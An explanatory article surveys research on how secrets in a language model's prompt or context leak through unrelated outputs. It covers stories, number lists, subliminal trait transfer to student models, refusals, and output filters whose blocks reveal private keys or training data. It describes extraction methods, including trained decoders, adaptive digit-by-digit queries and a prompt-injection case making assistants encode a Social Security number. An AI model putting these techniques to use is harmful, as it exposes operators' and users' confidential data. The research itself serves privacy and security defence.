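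Holtzman and West also had Opus and DeepSeek read the other models' stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to the right words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, and DeepSeek was right about 67% of Opus's stories. The text of these stories therefore contains clues that another model can find. For GPT-5.4's stories, Opus scored 43%, similarly below chance, and DeepSeek scored exactly 50%, no better than chance. These results are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 leaks the word when it has only been told not to reveal it.

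The scores also depended on the choice of words. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a list of fairly common English words, they fell to 66% for Llama 4, 63% for Opus and 60% for Sonnet. "Violin" suggests a setting more readily than "processing" does, and most confidential information is unlike either word. A string of digits has few associations that could shape a story, though Fairoze and colleagues did recover numeric secrets by a different method. Holtzman and West illustrate the practical risk with a company's financial assistant that must not mention a shortage of capital but fills a report on another subject with phrases about running out of money. They did not test such a case, and they left a formal study with human readers to future work.

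### When leakage grows

The secrecy instruction did make guessers less accurate for four models. When the system prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, guessers matched these models' stories 97% to 100% of the time. Telling the writer not to reveal the word lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama 4, DeepSeek and Sonnet, and from 99% to 42% for GPT-5.4. Guessers matched Opus's stories 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

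Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message increased the scores of all five models that Holtzman and West tested this way. DeepSeek's rose from 78% to 94% and Sonnet's from 71% to 87%, while Opus's barely changed. GPT-5.4 went from below chance to 56%. Operators who pass confidential documents along with the user's request may therefore be putting them where they are more likely to leak, although the experiment doesn't show why position matters.

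Larger models in the same family leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion scored 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models make better use of the system prompt and can write a wider variety of stories. Their explanation fits Smilga's observation about the smallest Qwen model.

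This trend isn't a reliable guide to how newer models behave. Secrets were among the hardest to infer from the writing of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so training evidently matters as well as size. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on the models that have since replaced these.

### Telling a model to hide the secret

The fourth system prompt asked the writer to avoid everything associated with the word. With this prompt, every model except DeepSeek scored well below chance in the two-story test. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at a wall, drives at more than ninety and smashes a desk. A guesser looking for a story about patience will choose the other one, because its writer was avoiding a different word and had no reason to avoid patience.

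An observer who knows about this habit can reverse the guesser's answers. Opus's 25% then becomes 75%, close to the 78% it scored when told only not to reveal the word. The change is clearest for GPT-5.4. If the two words are equally likely and the guesser's error rate is steady, an accuracy of 42% provides about 0.02 bits of information, while 8.8% provides 0.57 bits. By this measure, the stronger instruction made GPT-5.4's secret much easier to infer for an observer who has learned whether to reverse the answers.

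Guessers who had less information learned less from the stories. Across the seven models, they named the exact word in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary secrecy instruction and in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Holtzman and West also told guessers to look for topics that a story seemed to avoid, which raised the score for Opus's stories from 25% to 60% and for Grok's from 30% to 70%. Scores for the other models' stories stayed below 50%.

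Holtzman and West conclude that models can't be neutral about a secret and must write toward it or away from it. DeepSeek may be an exception. Its score when hiding was 47.5%, statistically indistinguishable from chance, and telling the guesser about avoidance didn't help. Its stories may have been neutral, or may have moved toward some words and away from others.

Sonnet's stories show how avoiding a secret can give it away, even when each story looks ordinary. When told to hide its word, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories mainly in a lighthouse, including those for "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader who knew this habit could infer from a story set elsewhere that the secret was one of only four or five of the 15 words, a gain of 1.6 to 1.9 bits. These figures are rough because there was only one story for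 each word. A semantic filter that blocked any story resembling the secret would leak information in the same way, because it would remove lighthouse stories only when the secret was "lighthouse".

The decoy worked better for some models than for others. Llama 4's score for the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while guessers identified the decoy 71% of the time. The scores for Opus and DeepSeek fell by 16 to 19 points, and their decoys leaked too. Sonnet showed no such shift. The result is promising for operators because a leaked decoy does no harm, but the researchers think it may be near the best that such a method can achieve.

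### Why stories leak and short jokes do not

Holtzman and West propose that secrets influence unrelated writing because open-ended writing requires many nearly arbitrary choices. For example, a request for a story doesn't determine whether the heroine works in an office or an orchestra. If the model gives the two settings about equal probability, a slight influence from the secret word "violin" can lead it to choose the orchestra, and it then has to write about instruments, a conductor and a rehearsal.

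A secret's small effects on a writer's choices can add up over a story. Suppose a writer makes 25 independent choices between two options, and the secret raises the probability of one option from 50% to 60% each time. A reader who guessed the direction of the secret's influence from one choice would be right 60% of the time, while a reader who went with the majority of all 25 would be right about 85% of the time. Real choices in a story depend on one another, so this is only an illustration.

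A model could mask a secret's influence on its writing with randomness, but current models' output isn't very random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The further-trained versions were worse at producing unpredictable output. They favored 7 when asked for random numbers, and in some states of simple games they became almost completely predictable. If a model writes much the same story each time it gets the same prompt, most of the difference between two stories comes from the difference between their prompts.

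Holtzman and West add that a model has to take account of a word to avoid it, so the word can influence the text. They cite the decoy results, in which guessers sometimes found the real secret (12 of 75 trials) and sometimes the decoy (9 of 75), but never both in the same trial. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, because even if the two kinds of success were unrelated, there would be about a one in five chance that no trial had both. Llama 4's almost complete switch from secret to decoy is better evidence, though it is based on the model's outputs and doesn't show what happens during the computation.

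Short jokes provide a test of the proposal, because they leave few choices open and models have strong favorites among them. The two-story scores for jokes of about 12 words ranged from 46% to 55%, which is consistent with no leakage. Opus told the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets, and the same joke about a library for the other four. A joke that stays the same can't carry information about which of those secrets is present. (An operator could also restrict a model's possible outputs deliberately, at a cost.)

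However, the guesser's score of 50% does not establish that nothing leaked, because the guesser was looking for a link in meaning between joke and word, and the definition of a leak is wider than that. Opus told the library joke all 15 times when it had no secret, so the atoms joke suggests that it has one. If a secret exists, the library joke suggests that the word is cactus, entropy, nostalgia or patience. Either difference might be due to chance or to some other change in the prompt, and repeated runs would be needed to find out.

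Longer formats help to separate the effect of length from that of freedom:

| Writer | Stories | Long jokes | Essays | Short jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 56.7% | 71.4% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 59.8% | 53.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 70.0% | 51.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 71.9% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 43.3% | 49.5% | 50.0% |

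The long jokes were about as long as the stories, and Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked in both. The essays averaged about 380 words, yet only Llama 4 clearly leaked in them, so length alone is not enough to cause leaks. Holtzman and West attribute the difference to the fixed structure of a five-paragraph essay. The result only partly fits their account, because the models were free to choose the essay's topic, and one might expect that choice to leak the secret. It did for Llama 4, which wrote about live music when its secret was "violin".

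### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader can connect a story's meaning with a secret. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model's outputs can carry information about its prompt even when they consist only of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. The observer here is another model that trains on the outputs.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers give one model, the teacher, a system prompt that says it loves cats. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers in the right format. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student starts as a copy of the teacher's underlying model but never sees the system prompt. When the researchers ask the student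 to name its favorite animal, it often names the cat.

How often a student model shows its teacher's preference depends on how the student is trained. Full fine-tuning can adjust all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each table of weights the product of two much narrower tables. The width of these narrower tables is called the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 2,000. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter named it 87% of the time.

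Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was a by-product of LoRA because it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues trace the peak at intermediate ranks to training every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With a learning rate suited to each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. It also transferred strongly with full fine-tuning on 500,000 sequences. So the effect doesn't require LoRA, and someone who trained only a fully fine-tuned student on a small sample could wrongly conclude that the data didn't carry the trait.

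Nief and colleagues also found that the trait tends to appear only when the student's system prompt matches the one used in training. In one test, a student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues found that the number sequences worked only when teacher and student shared a starting point, and offered a mathematical argument for why this should help. Under certain conditions, training a student on the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction if both began with the same weights. The trait comes along with the numbers because, in both models, the same weights affect both. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested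 this condition on small models with known training histories. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The results for the Pythia family, with one comparison against the OLMo family, were:

| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
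| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

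Tang and colleagues also counted how often the biased teacher began a reply with each number, then built artificial sequences by drawing numbers independently at those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models they tried, and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Part of the signal therefore lies in slight differences in frequency across thousands of replies, which a filter that examines replies one at a time could not detect.

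Filtering ordinary prose for meaning has also failed. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A language model given that preference removes answers with even subtle signs of it, but the student still acquires it. According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found faint traces in the remaining text that people and models could often identify. A better semantic filter might therefore have caught those answers, but it would find no such meaning in a list of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits have also passed through computer code and written reasoning, and finds that they fade only slowly when each student becomes the next one's teacher.

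These experiments mostly concern simple preferences and do not show that a student could learn a password this way. The teachers were not told to keep their preferences secret, and some prompts told the teacher to put its love of the animal into its answers. To discover a preference hidden in a system prompt, an observer would need thousands of the model's outputs and, for a strong signal, a copy of the underlying model to train. Anyone can download that copy if the model is open.

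## Avoidance as evidence

Leaving a secret out can reveal it to an observer who knows what the system would normally produce. Suppression is a model's tendency to avoid a value or theme that its instructions tell it to protect. In the story experiments, suppression made guessers do worse than chance, because writers told to hide a word steered their stories away from it. The size of such a leak is easier to calculate with numbers.

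### Finding a number by its absence

Suppose an assistant holds a code from 00 to 99, and a user keeps asking it for random two-digit numbers. The assistant never gives the code and is equally likely to give any of the other 99 numbers. Each wrong number has a 98/99 chance of not appearing in one answer and a (98/99)^n chance of not appearing in n answers, so on average 99 × (98/99)^n wrong numbers remain unseen.

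| Answers | Wrong numbers still unseen, on average | Chance that only the code is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | Practically none |
| 300 | 5 | Under 1% |
| 500 | 0.6 | About 53% |
| 750 | 0.05 | About 95% |

An output filter that quietly replaced every reply containing the code would produce the same gap, even if the model ignored the code. To avoid revealing the code, the assistant should give it about once in a hundred answers, as often as any other number, even though doing so looks like a mistake.

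Real models avoid a secret less completely than this. Fairoze and colleagues measure suppression as 1 − P(secret)/P(uniform). P(secret) is the share of N-digit numbers in a model's replies that match the secret, and P(uniform) is the chance rate, 10^−N, or one in a hundred for two digits. A model that never gives the secret scores 1, and one that gives it at the chance rate scores 0. Models produce some numbers more often than others, but averaging over randomly drawn secrets cancels out this bias.

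Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, so it gave the secret at 37% of the chance rate. If it chose evenly among the other numbers, a two-digit secret would appear about four times in 1,000 answers, and each other number about ten times. About three of the other 99 numbers would also appear four times or fewer by luck, so the observer could not be certain which number was the secret. The secret is easier to identify if the model normally favors it. If a model normally gives 47 in one answer out of ten, there is only a 0.5% chance that fifty answers would all lack it. However, the observer first has to learn which numbers the model normally favors.

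### The missing fission papers

In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium with Konstantin Petrzhak two years earlier, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April to urge that the Soviet Union start its own, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Censoring the papers hid what the Americans knew about fission, but it also revealed to readers who remembered the earlier papers that the Americans had something to hide.

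Silence can have several causes, though. Soviet nuclear research had stopped in 1941 because most physicists were doing war work, and American research might have stopped for the same reason. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says Flyorov inferred from the silence that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans were working on a bomb. He was right about the Anglo-Americans, but Germany had in effect decided not to build one, as Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

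The letter's influence is doubtful. According to Linda Hall Library's account, Stalin promptly set up a bomb program in response, but according to the museum's profile, *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. A British report that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote. Stalin ordered a research project on September 28, 1942, after further intelligence about German work.

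### Recovering numbers from eight models

Fairoze and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to eight proprietary models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a random number with one, two, four or eight digits in each model's system prompt, with an instruction never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then made ordinary requests, such as for 20 random numbers of a given length.

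To learn how each model's replies depended on the secret, the researchers invented 1,000 secrets of each length and collected ten replies to each of 18 prompts. They trained a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret's digits from the replies, and tested it on held-out examples. The decoder received only text, as any customer would. As a check, they trained decoders on data with the secrets shuffled, so that replies no longer matched their secrets. These decoders did almost no better than chance.

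The decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4, they got between 94.5% and 99.5% of the digits right. All the two-digit secrets in the test had also appeared in training, which is realistic because an observer can train a decoder on all hundred possibilities.

A four-digit secret is harder to find from gaps. The assistant in the example above would have to give about 92,000 numbers, instead of about 450, before the average number of wrong candidates fell to one. Fairoze and colleagues therefore worked one digit at a time. They asked for random four-digit numbers and predicted the first digit, then asked for numbers that began with that digit, and so on. An observer who knows the first three digits has ten candidates left and needs about 19 answers to reduce the wrong ones to one on average. This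 method recovered 82% of four-digit secrets exactly from Opus, compared with 44% for fixed prompts. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method did worse than fixed prompts, recovering 23% compared with 44%.

With eight-digit secrets, the decoders still got the first digit right every time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their average accuracy across all eight digits was 41%. Avoiding only the exact secret can't explain this, because ten million eight-digit strings begin with any given digit, and leaving out one of them has no visible effect on how often that digit comes first. The model must have been changing its choice of numbers more broadly, in a way that the suppression score doesn't measure.

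Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked secrets of four or more digits at a rate above chance. But when the secret was one digit, decoders identified it 99% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% of the time on GPT-5.4 nano.

These are best-case results for the observer. For each model and secret length, Fairoze and colleagues report whichever prompt, number of replies and decoder worked best. The observer must know which model is in use and how long the secret is, since the decoder predicts a fixed number of digits. The system prompt must also name the value to protect, because a general instruction to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. All the secrets were random, but people often choose dates as PINs, and those could be easier or harder to recover.

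Cost is a smaller obstacle. Collecting the full set of replies for two-digit secrets cost between $3 and $523 depending on the model, and the adaptive method for four digits cost about $5,000 on Opus. An observer pays this once, by querying the public model, and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on it. (In a separate experiment, the researchers used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads, to make personal assistants deliberately encode a Social Security number in their replies.)

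### Is avoidance the cause?

Fairoze and colleagues propose that suppression causes these leaks, and test the idea in four ways.

Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret most also tended to leak most, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 means identical orderings). Nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three leaky models compared, the correlation is 0.5, but three is too few models for this to be evidence of a relationship. GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret slightly more than Opus (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less. Its replies left the decoder with 5.54 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty, while Opus's left 4.18.

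In another test, the researchers placed several numbers of the same length in the context and told the model to protect only one. For the four models that leaked in this test, the decoder found the protected number far more often than chance, while its guesses matched the other numbers only about 1% of the time, which is the chance rate for two digits. The researchers seem to have trained the decoders only to find the protected number, so a decoder trained on the other numbers might also succeed. The models' own behavior is stronger evidence. Opus gave the protected number 2 to 11 times less often than the other numbers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave it.

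The same test suggests that leaks may be smaller in practice. When the researchers put the secret on one line of a personal file, among other numbers, instead of announcing it explicitly, exact recovery fell from 38% to 3% on Opus and from 49% to 1% on GPT-5.4, but stayed at about 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The third test varied the wording of the secrecy instruction without retraining the decoders, which had learned from the standard instruction. The table gives the percentage of digits they got right for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%. It omits the Grok models, which xAI had retired by then.

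| Model | Long formal policy | Strict rule, secret at the end | Standard instruction | One-line request | Personal file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 47% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 49% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 11% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 14% | 23% | 24% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 71% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

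Opus's secret was far easier to recover under the formal policy, which forbade the model to state, paraphrase, encode or confirm it, than under a one-line request to keep it private. Casual wordings produced almost no suppression, which fits the proposal that suppression causes the leak. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely and leaked about equally under every wording. The figures are rough because each comes from ten secrets. A decoder trained on one wording may also miss signals that appear only under another, so the casual instructions may be less safe than they look.

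The researchers also followed an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through its training. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits for the base model to 1.37 bits by the end. Most of the drop came from training on example conversations and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training on pairs of better and worse replies made no clear difference. This fits the idea that models leak more as they get better at following instructions. But if these figures are on the same 6.64-bit scale as the others, the base model was already leaking more than half of the secret before it was trained to follow instructions, and suppression is unlikely to explain that part.

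Experiments on small open models also suggest that a number can leak without suppression. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for ten different random even numbers below 10,000. Their observer needs no decoder because it has a copy of the model and knows the rest of the prompt. It inserts each possible PIN into the prompt, calculates the probability that the model would write the same list, and picks the PIN that gives the highest probability.

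From a single list, this method correctly identified which of four PINs the prompt contained, or that it contained none, 77% of the time (chance is 20%). The researchers then discarded every list that included the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. Using about 20 of the remaining lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, where each PIN had 10,000 possible values.

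Qwen included the PIN more often than chance would predict, so it wasn't avoiding it. About 2% of its lists contained the PIN, whereas a uniformly random choice would include any given even number in 0.2% of lists and an odd one in none. Stronger instructions also had the opposite effect from the one that Fairoze and colleagues found. Identification fell from 79% under the standard instruction to 60% when the prompt told the model not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44% when it warned of an audit for leaks. The observer used the right prompt each time, so a mismatched prompt can't explain the drop. More emphasis therefore doesn't always make a secret easier to recover, and the effect may depend on the model and on what the instruction asks for.

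### Ironic rebound

People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. The usual explanation is that checking for a forbidden thought brings it to mind. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open language models for a similar effect. The researchers used 5,000 prompts, each containing a topic and an instruction not to mention a certain word. After up to 1,024 tokens of other text, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the forbidden word.

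In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. This rebound was strongest when the text in between was about the same topic, and weakest when it repeated what had come before. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no rebound. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers switched off one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the components that draw information from earlier in the context. Some heads made the forbidden word less likely and others made it more likely, and the strongest of both kinds were in the middle of the network.

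These results don't establish that the prohibition itself causes the rebound, because an instruction not to mention sheep contains the word "sheep", and any recently used word may become more likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, included the missing comparison with prompts that simply mention a concept. They found that a forbidden concept remained detectable in the model's activations and affected the model's writing even when the word never appeared. But at the point where the model begins its reply, the concept's trace faded in the later layers of the network after a prohibition and stayed strong after a plain mention. So forbidding a concept seems to weaken its influence without removing it, which is less than a full rebound.

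An observer who knows a model's habits can use either rebound, which would make a forbidden value more likely to appear, or suppression, which makes it less likely, to infer the value. The explanation borrowed from psychology has also led to a proposed remedy. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that a model told not to reveal an answer stays anchored to it while writing out its reasoning, and that giving the model an outline to follow works better than the prohibition. Holtzman and West's use of decoy words is based on a similar idea.

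### Leaks in ordinary prose

In the number experiments, the prompts that leaked most asked for lists or grids of numbers with as many digits as the secret. Open-ended requests, such as those for recipes, quizzes or invented sports results, leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. This may seem to contradict the story experiments, in which open-ended writing leaked the most.

Holtzman and West attribute leaks in stories to the model's free choices, and such choices can also explain the difference here, provided that the secret can influence them. A model asked for 20 random two-digit numbers has 20 chances to give the secret or avoid it. A recipe also contains numbers, but the dish largely determines them. A secret code of 47 has little influence on the oven temperature, whereas a secret word can influence a story's setting. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked Qwen for numbers from 1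 to 10, it wrote nearly the same list whatever the PIN was, and identification of the PIN fell to chance.

Open-ended replies can still leak a smaller secret. Fairoze and colleagues gave six models a one-digit secret and 178 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. They removed every digit from the replies and trained simple decoders on the remaining text. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used the length of the reply identified the secret 41% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%. For Opus, a decoder that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning was right 61% of the time. All six models leaked to some degree. Ten possible secrets are far easier to tell apart than a hundred, and the decoders had seen all ten in training. But the decoders worked without any digits in the replies, so the signal can't have come directly from the models avoiding a digit.

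Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's writing reveals the memories it keeps about its user. They gave Opus random selections from 15 memories in one fictional user's profile and had it do everyday writing tasks. A decoder then judged from the text whether a particular memory had been in the context. It detected 64% of the memories that were there and wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't, a difference of 31.9 percentage points. A language model that only looked for explicit mentions detected 8% and wrongly reported 2%, a difference of 5.8 points.

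In one example, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for a court case, which both methods detected. Only the decoder detected that Opus also had a memory of the user reading two books about adoption, which the email did not mention.

The decoder's false alarms limit its use against any one person. When the researchers matched its false-alarm rate to that of the language model that looked for explicit mentions, the decoder detected 14% of the memories and the language model detected 8%. The decoder also chose between written memories it was given, so it could confirm a suspicion about someone but not discover a fact that nobody had thought to test.

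## What a refusal or a block reveals

A refusal, an error message or a blank reply to a question about a secret is still an output. If the system would have answered had the secret been different, the refusal is evidence about the secret. A refusal is also easier to notice than a missing number or an odd choice of setting, because it is explicit.

Suppose an output filter protects a two-digit code by blocking any reply that contains it, and a user asks the assistant to write out the numbers from 00 to 49. The code is below 50 if the filter blocks the list, and 50 or above if the list arrives. Either way the user gains one bit, and seven such requests are enough to identify one code among 100. Inferring the code from an assistant's avoidance of it is much slower, since an observer who did this needed about 450 random numbers to get nearly as far.

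### The salary auditor

Database researchers encountered this problem when they tried to publish statistics about confidential records without exposing any one person's entry. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, describe an auditor, a program that stands between the user and the database. When the user asks for the sum, average or maximum of chosen entries, the auditor returns either the true answer or "Denied". An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of questions and answers revealed anything forbidden, while an online auditor has to decide whether to release each answer before the user sees it.

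An obvious way to build an online auditor is to compute the true answer, run the offline check on it, and refuse if the check fails. The flaw in this design is that the refusals themselves can leak information. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of a paper first presented in 2005, takes its title from this flaw.

A database holds four employees' salaries, and its auditor has already disclosed that the largest is 9. A user then asks for the largest of the first three. The auditor refuses only if the answer would reveal someone's exact salary.

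| Largest of the first three | What the true answer would show | What the auditor does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The fourth salary is 9 or less | Answers "9" | The fourth salary is 9 or less |
| Less than 9 | The fourth salary is 9 | Refuses | The fourth salary is 9 |

The user knows the rule and can fill in the table as easily as the auditor can, so the refusal reveals the salary it was meant to protect. It still hides whether the largest of the first three is 8 or 3, which the rule was not meant to protect. If the four salaries all differ and each employee is equally likely to have the largest, the refusal raises the probability that the fourth employee has it from 25% to 100%, a gain of 2 bits. The answer "9" would have lowered that probability to zero, a gain of only 0.42 bits.

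A refusal can even reveal everyone's data at once. Suppose a user knows that three people's salaries add up to 15 and asks for the largest. If the auditor refuses, all three salaries must be 5. With any larger maximum, the user couldn't tell which person earned it, so the auditor would have had no reason to refuse.

### Deciding without the data

Kenthapadi and colleagues proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the data, to decide whether to refuse. It checks every set of salaries that fits the earlier answers, and refuses if the true answer under at least one of those sets would expose somebody's salary.

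In the example, the first three salaries might be 7, 4 and 2 and the fourth 9. These salaries fit what the user already knows, and the answer "7" would reveal that the fourth employee earns 9. The auditor must therefore refuse, even if the first employee actually earns 9. The method is called simulatable because the user could have run the same calculation and predicted the refusal before asking. Since the user can predict the refusal with certainty, it changes none of their beliefs.

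This protection means refusing some questions whose answers would be harmless. If the salaries differ and any order is equally likely, the original auditor would answer the question three times out of four, while the simulatable one never answers it. The simulatable auditor can still give the largest of the first two salaries, because whatever the answer is, two people could still be the one earning 9. The method only prevents refusals from revealing information, so the auditor still needs a sound rule for which answers to allow.

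The same remedy would work for the assistant with the two-digit code. If a filter blocked every two-digit number, whatever the code was, its blocks would reveal nothing about the code. But the assistant could no longer mention a price of $35 or a meeting on the 14th. Operators are unlikely to accept that, and they usually make a filter more precise by specifying what it should protect. For example, an operator might give a filter model the secret so that it can recognize paraphrases. The filter then catches more leaks in the text, but each block also becomes better evidence about the secret.

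Many refusals are harmless by this standard. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is responding to the topic of the request, and the user could have predicted the refusal. The danger arises when the decision depends on something the user doesn't know.

### Filters that reveal the training data

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies filters whose decisions depend on a model's training data. It defines a privacy side channel as a part of the system around the model, such as a filter, that lets an attacker learn much more about private data than the model alone would. One example is a memorization filter that, like Ippolito and colleagues', blocks exact sequences from the training data.

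If a filter blocks every exact copy of training text, any sequence that appears in a reply must have been absent from the training data, though it may closely resemble text that was included. A filter meant to keep the training data private therefore lets someone confirm that a particular text was not in it.

Showing that a text was in the data is harder. When the model doesn't write an expected sequence, the filter may have stopped it, or other words may simply have been more likely. Debenedetti and colleagues distinguished these cases in two ways. They compared replies with the filter on and off, a setting users could change in GitHub's Copilot. They also made the sequence so likely in the context that a capable model would almost certainly write it unless something intervened.

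Researchers estimated when GitHub had collected Copilot's training data. They sampled dated changes to tqdm, a popular programming library, and checked which new code Copilot would write with its filter on. The test misjudged several of the older changes, probably because the filter matched text loosely. But Copilot could write the code from every sampled change made after October 2021, so the researchers inferred that the data ended around then. That date matched the training cutoff of other OpenAI models of the time. The experiment covered one library and revealed only a date, but it worked on a commercial system whose filter they couldn't inspect.

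Their other experiment concerned private keys, and it was a simulation. They gave the GPT-Neo models a filter containing every 20-token sequence in the training data, and added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list. The models themselves had never trained on those keys. By observing what the filter blocked, the researchers recovered about 90% of the keys:

| Model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
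|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The size of the model made almost no difference, as one would expect when all the information comes from the filter. The filter revealed so much because it reacted to short pieces of a key. Guessing a whole key at once would be hopeless, but an observer who can confirm one small piece at a time can recover it through a long series of easy guesses. Training methods that limit what a model memorizes offer no protection here, because the filter uses the data directly.

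This attack was possible because the filter was always on and matched text exactly, the keys began with a standard header that anybody could supply, and the provider allowed hundreds of thousands of queries. The attack also required the filter to list text that occurred only once. A list restricted to repeated text, like the one in Ippolito and colleagues' experiments, would have left out a key that somebody had published by mistake on a single page, but it also wouldn't have stopped the model from copying that page.

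Some commercial systems still showed users such blocks in 2025. Google's, for example, sent Ahmed and colleagues a link about copyrighted material instead of a reply. Whether a message like that reveals what is in the training data depends on what the filter compares the text with. If the filter checks a separate list of protected books, the message would reveal only what is on that list.

A developer could protect private keys by blocking any text in the format of a private key, without checking the training data. The filter would then treat real and invented keys alike. Programmers would lose the made-up keys in tutorials, but that is a minor loss. No comparable rule exists for novels or news articles, because no format sets them apart from other prose.

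Some filters reveal what other customers have asked. To catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts, a provider may compare each request with recent requests from all users and reject those that are too similar. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a filter for image classifiers. They submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then submitted the same images again along with 1,000 new ones. The filter rejected all the repeated images and none of the new ones, so an attacker with a copy of a picture could find out whether anyone had uploaded it. Comparing requests only within each account would prevent this leak, but the filter would no longer catch attackers who use many accounts. The researchers point out a similar problem with services that store a model's outputs to identify its writing later, since anyone can check whether another user received a particular text.

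### The names ChatGPT couldn't say

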